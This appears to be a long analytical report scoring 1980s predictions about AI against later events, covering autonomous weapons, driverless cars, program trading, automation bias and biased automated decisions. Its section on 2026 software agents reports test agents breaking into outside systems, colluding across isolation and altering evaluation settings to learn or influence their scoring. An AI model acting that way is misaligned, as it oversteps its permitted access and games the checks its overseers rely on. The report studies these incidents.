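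A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a human target by itself or killed anyone. In Ukraine, electronic jamming has given both sides a strong reason to automate. Many drones there can keep tracking a target an operator has picked after they lose the radio signal. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian model, the V2U, that can search for and select targets by itself.

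The assessors predicted that people would be removed from the decision better than they predicted why. The working party gave a reason other than jamming. When a drone's signal is jammed, its operator may have plenty of time to judge but no connection to the drone.

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, mainly under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each attack.

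### Reactors and cars

Long before the 1980s, reactors had fixed circuits that automatically shut them down in an emergency when a measurement crossed a limit. So the fifth claim must mean something more, such as a program that diagnoses an accident and chooses the response. No regulator seems to have let such a program replace a reactor's operators. The claim was untested at the end of 2000, when programs that could make that kind of decision were rare everywhere, and it has not come true since they became common.

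Keeping the decision with people probably does not always make a reactor safer, either. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators reduced it because they misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted.

Cars have gone much further. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, the same kind of missing rule that made the pump program recommend a new filter. But a safety driver at the wheel was supposed to be watching the road, so a person still had authority over the car.

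The first clear case came in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi steered for the kerb, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about six metres. Nobody was on board to see that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi project the following year.

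The sixth claim therefore came true, 34 years after the warning and through programs that learn from examples. The warning that people would get hurt can be right even if driverless cars hurt fewer people than the cars they replace, and evidence from Waymo suggests they do. The company, which opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving in the same cities and found far fewer crashes with injuries. The figures come from Waymo's own researchers, but the distance is long enough to take them seriously.

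### The software agents of 2026

A software agent is an AI program that carries out a task in many steps, usually without asking a person before each one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "AI #195", five agents also got into OpenAI's own research computers that month and changed some of the evaluation's settings.

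"An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

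These incidents fit Hawkins's definition almost exactly, because the programs took actions of some consequence that no person with authority over the target had agreed to. The Anthropic cases also match one of the working party's five ways for a system to fail, a wrong stored fact, because the models had been given a false account of where they were.

The rest of the mechanism fits badly. The working party expected designers to deliberately hand a decision to a machine because people were too slow to make it. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had decided that a program should choose whether to attack an outside company. The developers had given the agents a task and general abilities, and the agents did things nobody had authorised. A missile battery in automatic mode may fire at the wrong aircraft, but it does not search for the people who will evaluate its accuracy. None of the British, German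 or American assessments discussed here describes this danger.

In 1989 the working party feared that no test could be realistic enough, so errors would appear only in use. In 2026 the tests themselves caused the harm, because they were connected to the real world. Making tests more realistic, the obvious response to the 1989 warning, can therefore create a new risk when the program being tested can act.

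The agents are a late example of machines acting without a human decision, but the assessors deserve little credit for foreseeing them. The agents do not change any verdict, because the claims that came true had already come true with the Phalanx, the Patriot and the Cruise taxi.

### The verdicts

DARPA's forecasts were due in 1993, and their lag runs to the first version that worked.

| Claim | Source | End of 2000, or 1993 for DARPA | December 2026 | Lag |
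|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn how reliable a battlefield system is only when it fails in combat | British working party, 1989 | Came true later or through another technology | Came true later or through another technology | 2 years (Dhahran, 1991) |
| People drop out of the decision to fire at incoming missiles | British working party, 1989 | Came true later or through another technology | Came true later or through another technology | 2 years (USS *Jarrett*, 1991) |
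| People drop out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons | British working party, 1989 | Did not come true | Did not come true | None |
| Secrecy keeps the public from examining military systems | British working party, 1989 | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | None |
| Programs take over emergency decisions in reactors | British working party, 1989 | Untested | Did not come true | None |
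| Programs drive vehicles with nobody in control, and people get hurt | British working party, 1989 | Untested | Came true later or through another technology | 34 years (Cruise, 2023) |
| Unforeseen events make military programs react wrongly | Ornstein, Smith and Suchman, 1985 | Came true as described | Came true as described | 6 years (Dhahran, 1991) |
| A full missile defence fails catastrophically in its first real use | OTA, 1988 | Untested | Untested | None |
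| A vehicle crosses 50 km of open country by itself | DARPA, 1983 | Did not come true | Came true later or through another technology | 22 years (desert race, 2005) |
| A pilot's associate advises on tactics in combat aircraft | DARPA, 1983 | Did not come true | Did not come true | None |
| A battle management system helps naval commanders | DARPA, 1983 | Came true as described | Came true as described | 4 years (Pearl Harbor, 1987) |

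## Computers that trade with each other

Exchanges record every trade, so warnings about trading programs are easier to check than warnings about missiles. Tebbutt reports three such warnings from the British working party. The first was that the whole market would sink if all the trading computers sold at once. The second was that firms with the best programs would take the profits, because their computers could spot ever subtler trends. The third was that the programs would eventually follow trends that came from "the buying and selling activities of other computer programs" and not from the economy.

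A fourth warning, from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Bulls and Bears* (1990), was that computer-assisted trading strategies could cause sharp, brief price swings or spread a wave of buying or selling from one market to the next. OTA wrote the report, a study of American securities markets, for two committees of the House of Representatives.

The programs behind these warnings applied fairly simple formulas to very large sums, and few of them were expert systems. OTA found only a handful of firms experimenting with expert systems that would replace traders, partly because there was little agreement on who the experts were. In 1988 the financial industry spent about $50 million developing expert systems, a quarter of what Ford spent.

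### How the strategies worked

Program trading means buying or selling a group of stocks at once. The New York Stock Exchange counted any trade in 15 or more stocks worth over $1 million as a program trade. Furbush, in *Program Trading in Context*, argued that this had nothing to do with computers, since people made the decisions and the "program" was only the list of trades. That goes too far, because trading hundreds of stocks together was hardly practical without a computer, though people could do it if they had to. On 14 April 1988, when the exchange asked its members not to send such orders through its computer system, 13 of the 14 firms then doing index arbitrage carried on by hand, according to OTA.

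Index arbitrage made up about half of all program trading. It uses stock-index futures, contracts that pay out according to the average price of a list of shares on a set date. On 27 January 1989 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at 293.82, while the March future closed at 296.30. A trader who bought the shares and sold the future at those prices would make 2.48 points before costs, wherever the index stood in March. If it stood at 300, for example, the trader would have gained 6.18 points on the shares and lost 3.70 on the future.

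Arbitrageurs keep the stock and futures markets in line by buying whatever is cheap and selling whatever is expensive. This also spreads a fall in one market to the other. If heavy selling pushes futures below their proper price, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares, so share prices fall too.

Pension funds and other large investors used portfolio insurance to limit their losses, typically to 5 per cent. Following a formula, they sold futures or shares as prices fell, and sold more if prices fell further. The use of portfolio insurance quadrupled in the first nine months of 1987, by which time it covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. OTA saw one danger in many funds using similar formulas, and another in the funds having to sell when prices were already dropping.

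An invented example shows how this can feed on itself. Suppose that the formulas sell $3 billion of shares for every 1 per cent the market falls, and that every $1 billion of sales pushes the market down by another 0.2 per cent. Bad news causes a first fall of 1 per cent. The formulas sell $3 billion, which lowers prices by 0.6 per cent. They respond by selling $1.8 billion more, which lowers prices by 0.36 per cent, and so on. Each fall is 0.6 times the one before, so the total comes to

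1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 per cent.

If nervous buyers stay away and each $1 billion of sales therefore lowers prices by 0.4 per cent, each fall will be 1.2 times as large as the one before.

| Round | Fall with buyers present | Fall with buyers staying away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 1.20% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 1.44% |
| 4 | 0.22% | 1.73% |
| Total after four rounds | 2.18% | 5.37% |
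| Final total | 2.50% | No limit until the selling stops or buyers return |

The formulas are identical in both columns. A shortage of buyers turns a morning of falling prices into a crash, and the programs can also cause that shortage if people expect them to keep selling.

### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or nearly 23 per cent. A presidential task force under the banker Nicholas Brady estimated that portfolio insurers' formulas had required the sale of $20 billion to $30 billion of shares within days, and concluded that the insurers had "played a dominant role". Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, also thought that program trading had made the fall faster and worse. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where investors traded the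 futures, disagreed, as did the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates the futures markets.

Furbush, then an economist at the SEC, divided the days around the crash into five-minute intervals and found that prices did not systematically fall further when program selling was heaviest. The market fell twice as fast on the afternoon of the 19th as in the morning, even though arbitrageurs were dropping out. Furbush compares them to firefighters, who are found wherever there is a fire. The finding contradicted the SEC's own market regulation staff, and the agency did not publish it until May 1989, after months of negotiation over the wording.

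The comparison suits arbitrageurs, who buy in one market what they sell in the other, but not portfolio insurers, who only sold. Furbush's test covered the insurers too, but it could easily miss their main effect, because a dealer who expected billions of dollars of further sales had good reason to stop buying before they arrived. Portfolio insurers accounted for 15 per cent of sales that day, but that figure understates their share because about half of all reported sales came from dealers and other middlemen passing shares along. Excluding those sales, OTA put the insurers' share at about 30 per cent, and they may have tried to sell twice as much as they did.

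Falls in foreign markets are stronger evidence against blaming the programs. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 had fallen by more than 20 per cent in October 1987, although few had much computerised trading. So the formulas probably did not start the crash, but they probably made it deeper in New York. OTA leaned the same way, finding the explanation based on formulas and futures the most credible but admitting that the statistics could not settle the matter.

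Whether the British working party foresaw this crash depends on when it wrote its finance chapter. Richard Thomas, a reviewer in Ravetz and colleagues, suspected an early date, but his only reason was that the chapter "seems dated already", and nobody seems to have confirmed the date. Tebbutt's comparison with the 1987 crash suggests a later one. If the comparison comes from the book, the working party must have written or revised that passage after the crash.

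The warning would not be very original even if the chapter turned out to be early. *Computerized Trading Won't Change Capitalism's Casino*, a Los Angeles Times article, was already arguing against the same fear in October 1986. It pointed out that selling panics did not require computers, since the market had fallen 12.8 per cent on 28 October 1929 and 5.7 per cent on 28 May 1962 without any. Because the chapter's date is unknown, the working party gets no credit for the 1987 crash.

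### The flash crash of May 2010

In 1990 program trading made up about 13 per cent of the shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and people still made most of the decisions. The SEC reported that by January 2010 estimates typically attributed half or more of American share trading to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. The British claims assumed that programs would trade with each other on a large scale without human approval, so they were still untested at the end of 2000 but had been tested by the end of 2010.

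In September 2010, the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report reconstructing the events of 6 May. The Dow was already down about 2.5 per cent that day, amid worries about Greek government debt, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 index futures worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

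High-frequency programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Arbitrageurs spread the fall to shares, and the main indexes, already down more than 4 per cent, dropped another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes. As buyers disappeared, a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

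The Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and most prices had recovered by three o'clock, about 15 minutes later. The Dow, which had been down almost 1,000 points, closed 3.2 per cent lower. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most absurd prices.

The exchange's owner objected that the fund's sale was too small a part of the trading to have caused the crash. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with helping to cause it by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but had not started it.

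The 2010 fall was the closest the working party's main warning came to being right, but prices recovered too soon for a fall "like a rock". After the 1987 crash, the Dow took almost two years to regain its earlier peak. There have been worse days since 2010, including 16 March 2020, when the S&P 500 lost 12 per cent, but the pandemic is enough to explain that one. The verdict is "did not come true", although anyone who counts a 5 per cent fall, however brief, would have to choose "came true later".

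The claim about programs following other programs was much more accurate. The fund's program treated rising volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but the volume came largely from other programs passing the same contracts around. The working party was describing subtle trends from which a firm could make a quick profit, and for those the claim came true 21 years later. It would be false if it meant that all price movements would lose touch with the economy.

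OTA's warning was a safer prediction because it needed only one of two things to happen and described something OTA thought was already happening. The evidence on volatility was mixed. OTA counted two days between 1955 and 1982 on which share prices fell by more than 4 per cent, and ten between 1982 and the middle of 1990. The economist William Schwert replied that, apart from brief episodes such as October 1987, prices had not been unusually volatile in the 1980s. Furbush found more program trading on volatile days, but thought the volatility had attracted the traders.

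The evidence that selling pressure spread was better. In a 1990 study for the New York exchange, Lawrence Harris, George Sofianos and James Shapiro found that changes in futures prices set off program trades, which then moved share prices. The claim therefore came true as described, though OTA deserves more credit for diagnosing the problem than for predicting it.

### Who made the money

The working party expected the best programs to win by finding subtler trends. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician James Simons, succeeded this way, using programs to search price records for faint patterns. Its Medallion fund earned about 66 per cent a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). But one fund's success is not enough to show that the best programs generally take the profits.

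Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill found broader evidence in the London Stock Exchange's message records from 2015. When a price became out of date, several firms' programs raced to trade on it before anyone corrected it. There was about one such race a minute in each large British company's shares, and the winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won more than 80 per cent of the races. The claim came true 26 years after the book, although winning depended more on speed than on subtlety.

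A software error on 1 August 2012 cost Knight Capital, one of the largest dealers in American shares, more than $460 million. The company had put new software on seven of its eight order computers and forgotten the eighth. That computer still contained old code, which the new orders accidentally activated. The old code kept sending out orders because it no longer registered when customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it bought and sold 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Knight had to find rescuers within days, and a competitor took it over the following year.

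The episode barely affected the market as a whole. Knight's program bought high and sold low, and whoever was on the other side of the trades made money. The working party had imagined many programs making the same mistake together, but Knight's mistake alone was enough to ruin the firm. The error also had nothing to do with judging the market, so better trading rules would not have helped.

### Did circuit breakers show that anyone listened?

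A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. Supporters told OTA that a pause gives people time to think, arrange credit and find buyers. Critics replied that a halt traps frightened investors, whose orders pile up until trading resumes. In the invented example above, a successful pause would move the market from the right-hand column to the left.

That is roughly what the five-second pause did in 2010. The market-wide circuit breakers did not stop trading that day because they required a fall of at least 10 per cent. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent and added limits for individual shares. The revised market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each.

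China's experience supports the critics. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. Investors who feared being locked in seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the government then suspended the rule.

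The British working party's main claim might deserve "untested" instead of "did not come true" if circuit breakers prevented the crash it described. But the New York exchange introduced its first market-wide halts in October 1988, after the Brady task force had recommended them and before the British book appeared. Nothing suggests that the people who later revised the rules had read the book, and they were reacting to crashes they had lived through. The rules may well have prevented a worse fall in 2010, but the Brady task force would deserve the credit for that.

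### Trading floors and the 24-hour market

OTA also predicted where and when people would trade. Its most precise prediction was that Globex, an electronic system for trading futures outside normal hours, would be ready in 1990 or 1991. The two big Chicago futures exchanges were developing Globex with the news company Reuters, and it opened in June 1992.

At the time, Chicago's futures traders stood in tiered pits and shouted their bids. OTA thought the exchanges were taking a calculated risk, because Globex might eventually put the pits out of business. The pits were still busy in 2000, but by July 2015, when the exchanges' merged owner closed most of them, they handled about 1 per cent of its futures trading.

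*Trading Around the Clock* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1990) said that electronic systems could completely replace face-to-face markets, but considered a split into two tiers more likely. Electronic systems would trade the shares of 500 to 1,000 multinational companies around the world, while most other companies' shares would stay on traditional markets at home. In 2000 the American market was almost the reverse. Many of the largest multinationals still traded on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, while thousands of smaller companies traded electronically on Nasdaq. Electronic trading then spread to both groups. The New York Stock Exchange still has a floor but no longer depends on it. When the exchange closed the floor for two months in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic, trading continued on computers.

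OTA was also confident that the world was moving towards electronic trading around the clock. In June 1990 the New York exchange announced that it would prepare for continuous trading by 2000, although its officials doubted there would be any real demand before then. In 2000 its main session still ended at 4 p.m. Index futures were trading almost around the clock by then, but shares took much longer. In May 2023 the broker Robinhood began letting customers trade some companies' shares 24 hours a day, five days a week.

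OTA was right about the direction of both changes but gave few dates. Technology rarely delayed the changes. OTA observed that exchanges had designed their computer systems to protect the middlemen who earned their living on the trading floor, who were often members of the exchanges.

### Programs that learn to trade

The formulas of 1987 did only what people had written into them. Newer programs can learn a strategy from experience, so they might learn something nobody wanted. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) by simulating a market in which several programs had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively, and earned more than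 they would have by competing.

They did this in two ways. When prices were fairly calm, a program could detect from the price that a rival had traded too aggressively, and it responded by trading aggressively itself. The threat of this punishment deterred the programs from trading too aggressively. When prices were noisy, the programs got a few bad results from aggressive trading and stopped trying it, even though it would have been profitable in the long run. The researchers call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflected the programs' information less well, and other investors paid more to trade.

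The working party had assumed that programs would compete and that the best would win. If real trading programs behave like the simulated ones, several firms could instead share the profits without agreeing to. That would be hard to prosecute, since American competition law generally requires an agreement. But the simulated programs were simple learners in a small artificial market, and the study does not show that real firms' programs collude.

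Regulators are more worried about programs behaving alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time when markets are under stress. It added that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had listed correlated trading among the main risks of AI in November 2024. In October 2025 it reported that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms used AI.

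The concern about similar models closely resembles OTA's account of the similar formulas of 1987, but there is some evidence against it. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, repeated a classic experiment on herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models copied other traders less often than people had and relied more on their own information. But instructions to maximise profit could make them follow the herd, and a trading firm would presumably give them such instructions.

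### The verdicts

| Claim | Source | End of 2000, or 1991 for Globex | December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs selling together sink the whole market | British working party, 1989 | Untested | Did not come true | None |
| Firms with the best programs take the profits | British working party, 1989 | Untested | Came true later or through another technology | 26 years (London, 2015) |
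| Programs follow trends made by other programs | British working party, 1989 | Untested | Came true later or through another technology | 21 years (flash crash, 2010) |
| Computer-assisted strategies cause short-term volatility or spread pressure between markets | OTA, 1990 | Came true as described | Came true as described | 0 years (already happening) |
| Globex is ready in 1990 or 1991 | OTA, 1990 | Did not come true | Came true later or through another technology | 2 years (1992) |
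| Electronic trading puts Chicago's futures pits out of business | OTA, 1990 | Did not come true | Came true later or through another technology | 25 years (2015) |
| Shares trade electronically around the clock | OTA, 1990 | Did not come true | Came true later or through another technology | 33 years (Robinhood, 2023) |
| Multinationals trade electronically while most other shares stay on traditional markets | OTA, 1990 | Did not come true | Did not come true | None |

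## Misplaced trust, biased decisions and harms nobody warned of

Most expert systems only gave advice, so people could reject a bad answer, but the British working party doubted that they would. Jim Hawkins's review in Ravetz and colleagues lists "uncritical acceptance" of a system's advice and "misplaced belief" in its wisdom among the book's warnings. The harm from such trust depends on how often the advice is wrong, and the working party named five ways a system can fail.

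### The five failures

All five have happened since 1989, though none of the following cases involved an expert system.

*Wrong information.* In January 1991 police in Phoenix, Arizona, stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. Their computer showed a warrant for his arrest, so they arrested him. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but nobody had deleted it.

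*Unreliable rules.* Many American hospitals used a program from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it on 27,697 patients in Michigan. It missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays.

*A term with two meanings.* In December 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines flight to Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, which their charts labelled "R". The computer's database used "R" for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards Romeo and later hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

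*Unexpected input.* The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The new rocket gained sideways speed faster, and the number recording that speed became too large for the memory set aside for it. Both guidance computers shut down, and the rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds after launch.

*Values that the people affected do not share.* Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that picked American patients for extra care by the predicted cost of their treatment. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Ranking by illness would have raised Black patients' share of those picked from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

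These cases show that the list was sensible, but it is too vague to score as a forecast because Tebbutt's paraphrase does not indicate how often the working party expected each failure. If one case is enough to confirm a prediction, the list could hardly have been wrong, since it would fit almost any software. A stricter test would require the failures to be common, and five cases are too few to show whether they were.

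### Do people accept advice uncritically?

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment, "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999). Students carried out a simulated flight task, some of them with a program that pointed out events and recommended responses. The program was usually right, and the students could check it against gauges that were always right. On the events that the program failed to point out, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the program recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed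 it about 65 per cent of the time.

The same thing had already happened at sea. In June 1995 the cable to the satellite navigation antenna on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda. The system went on estimating the ship's position without allowing properly for wind and current. The officers trusted the position on the screen for more than 30 hours, although they had other ways to check it. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was, but nobody was hurt.

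Expert systems had a similar effect in the laboratory. Jaap Dijkstra (1999) gave people with legal training three cases and wrong advice from an expert system, and most of their decisions agreed with that advice. But the real-world damage before 2000 came from other software, so the verdict on the working party's warning is "came true later or through another technology", with a lag of six years.

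Training does not seem to solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others.

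Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

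These figures also show why trusting a program can be reasonable. If the assistant is right with probability p, having it helps on average when

25p > 15(1 − p), or p > 0.375.

On these puzzles, people would do better with an assistant that was right only 40 per cent of the time than with none. The experiments deliberately include many program errors, so they show how people behave when a program is wrong, but not how often people come to harm. The working party was right about the behaviour, but that does not mean people should have used such programs less.

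People can also trust a program too little. By Tebbutt's account, computers predicted the great storm of October 1987, but forecasters did not believe them. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched a program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the program do better. The warning about too much trust therefore applies only where users have not noticed the program failing, as on the *Royal Majesty*.

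The explanation part of an expert system, which listed the rules behind an answer, was supposed to be a safeguard. John Nicholls, another reviewer in Ravetz and colleagues, wrote that few users would be able to judge the chain of reasoning, so it would only make the system look more correct. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) similarly found that explanations from modern AI made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check. That is compatible with Nicholls's prediction, which was about users who could not check.

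### The admissions program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wanted to save time reading applications and make selection more consistent. In the 1970s he studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates for interview and wrote a program to do the same. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that in 1979 the school tested the program alongside its human selectors, and its choices matched theirs 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

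The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. Some staff noticed during an internal review that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces. Franglen replied that these rules came from earlier admissions and would make little difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality.

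The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial, the program may have denied an interview to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or origin. Many staff did not know what was in the program, and those who did failed to report the bias. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

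The editorial stressed that the program had copied the selectors' existing bias rather than introduced a new one. The school had tested the program by checking that it agreed with the selectors, so the test could not have revealed a bias they shared. The more closely the program copied them, the more successful it looked. But the program also made the discrimination easier to prove, because an investigator could read its list of points. Selectors at Westminster Medical School left no such list, and 5 per cent of students there had non-European names, compared with about 12 per cent at St George's.

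The program closely resembled an expert system because it took its rules from human specialists. But it only added and subtracted points, which a clerk could have done by hand, and it had no chain of inference or explanation component.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered whole years. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights, a method called income averaging.

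An invented example shows the mistake. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and receives A$500 of benefit in each. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13, when she claims nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose people lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above A$100 in a fortnight. The program then calculates that she received too much in each fortnight without work:

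(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights.

She owes nothing but has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. In July 2023 a royal commission found that the scheme had produced inaccurate debts and broken social security law. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. AAP puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

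Misplaced trust in a machine explains Robodebt less well than it explains St George's. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, so some officials had good reason to doubt it. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who pointed out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system and took the commission's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. A human in the loop might not have been enough, because an official who averaged incomes by hand would have produced the same false debts more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, which would have exposed the averaging.

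### How far the reports foresaw these cases

The St George's case became public in early 1988, a year before the British book appeared. None of the book's three reviewers mentions the case or racial discrimination, though the point about values that people do not share comes close. The Enquete-Kommission des Deutschen Bundestages limited its report to production and medicine, so it had less reason to consider admissions or welfare. In 1992 Goebel and colleagues included chapters on liability, copyright, labour law and data protection, but none on discrimination.

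The British working party saw expert systems in welfare mainly as an opportunity. Tebbutt describes a program that would guide a benefits clerk through the regulations to help a claimant establish what they were owed. Robodebt instead used automation to take money back from claimants, with little involvement from clerks.

The computer scientist Richard Rosenberg came much closer. In 1988 he described "computer matching", in which officials compared records from different files to find people who had claimed benefits while earning money. He objected that it tended to presume guilt, and expected AI to encourage its wider use. OTA had already covered matching in a 1986 study of privacy, and in 1988 Congress required federal agencies to verify a match independently before cutting anyone's benefits. The people who best anticipated Robodebt were therefore studying ordinary databases.

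| Claim | Source | End of 2000 | December 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems fail in five listed ways | British working party, 1989 | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | None |
| People accept a program's advice uncritically | British working party, 1989 | Came true later or through another technology | Came true later or through another technology | 6 years (*Royal Majesty*, 1995) |
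| Explanations make wrong advice look right | Nicholls, 1990 | Untested | Came true later or through another technology | 31 years (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) |
| AI spreads record matching that presumes guilt | Rosenberg, 1988 | Untested | Came true later or through another technology | 27 years (Robodebt, 2015) |

### The 1980s warnings beside today's list of harms

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into eight categories. Bias and privacy, which had their own headings in the January 2025 edition, are worth adding because the 1980s cases involve both.

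In the table, "named" means a 1980s text on AI described the harm itself, and "touched on" means it described something related. A harm marked "not found" may still appear in the British or Bundestag reports, which are known mainly through other people's accounts.

| Harm today | 1980s texts | Closest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and other criminal uses | Not found | None |
| Influence and manipulation | Touched on | Nicholls on people influenced by mechanisms they do not understand |
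| Cyberattacks | Not found | None |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not found | None |
| Unreliable systems | Named | The five failures |
| Loss of control | Touched on | Autonomous weapons; Rosenberg on science fiction |
| Effects on jobs | Named | OTA and Rosenberg |
| Loss of human autonomy | Named | Uncritical acceptance of advice |
| Bias | Touched on | Values that the people affected do not share |
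| Privacy | Named | Hawkins and Rosenberg |

Some of the gaps are easy to excuse, because an expert system that configured computers could not forge a voice or help somebody design a virus, and a study of expert systems had no reason to discuss either. OTA had less excuse, because it also studied programs that handled language and images. *Information Technology R&D*, the full OTA report that contains the AI case study, mentions programs that might one day write documents, but its example is instruction manuals. The report singles out employment and competition with the human intellect among the "profound questions" about society.

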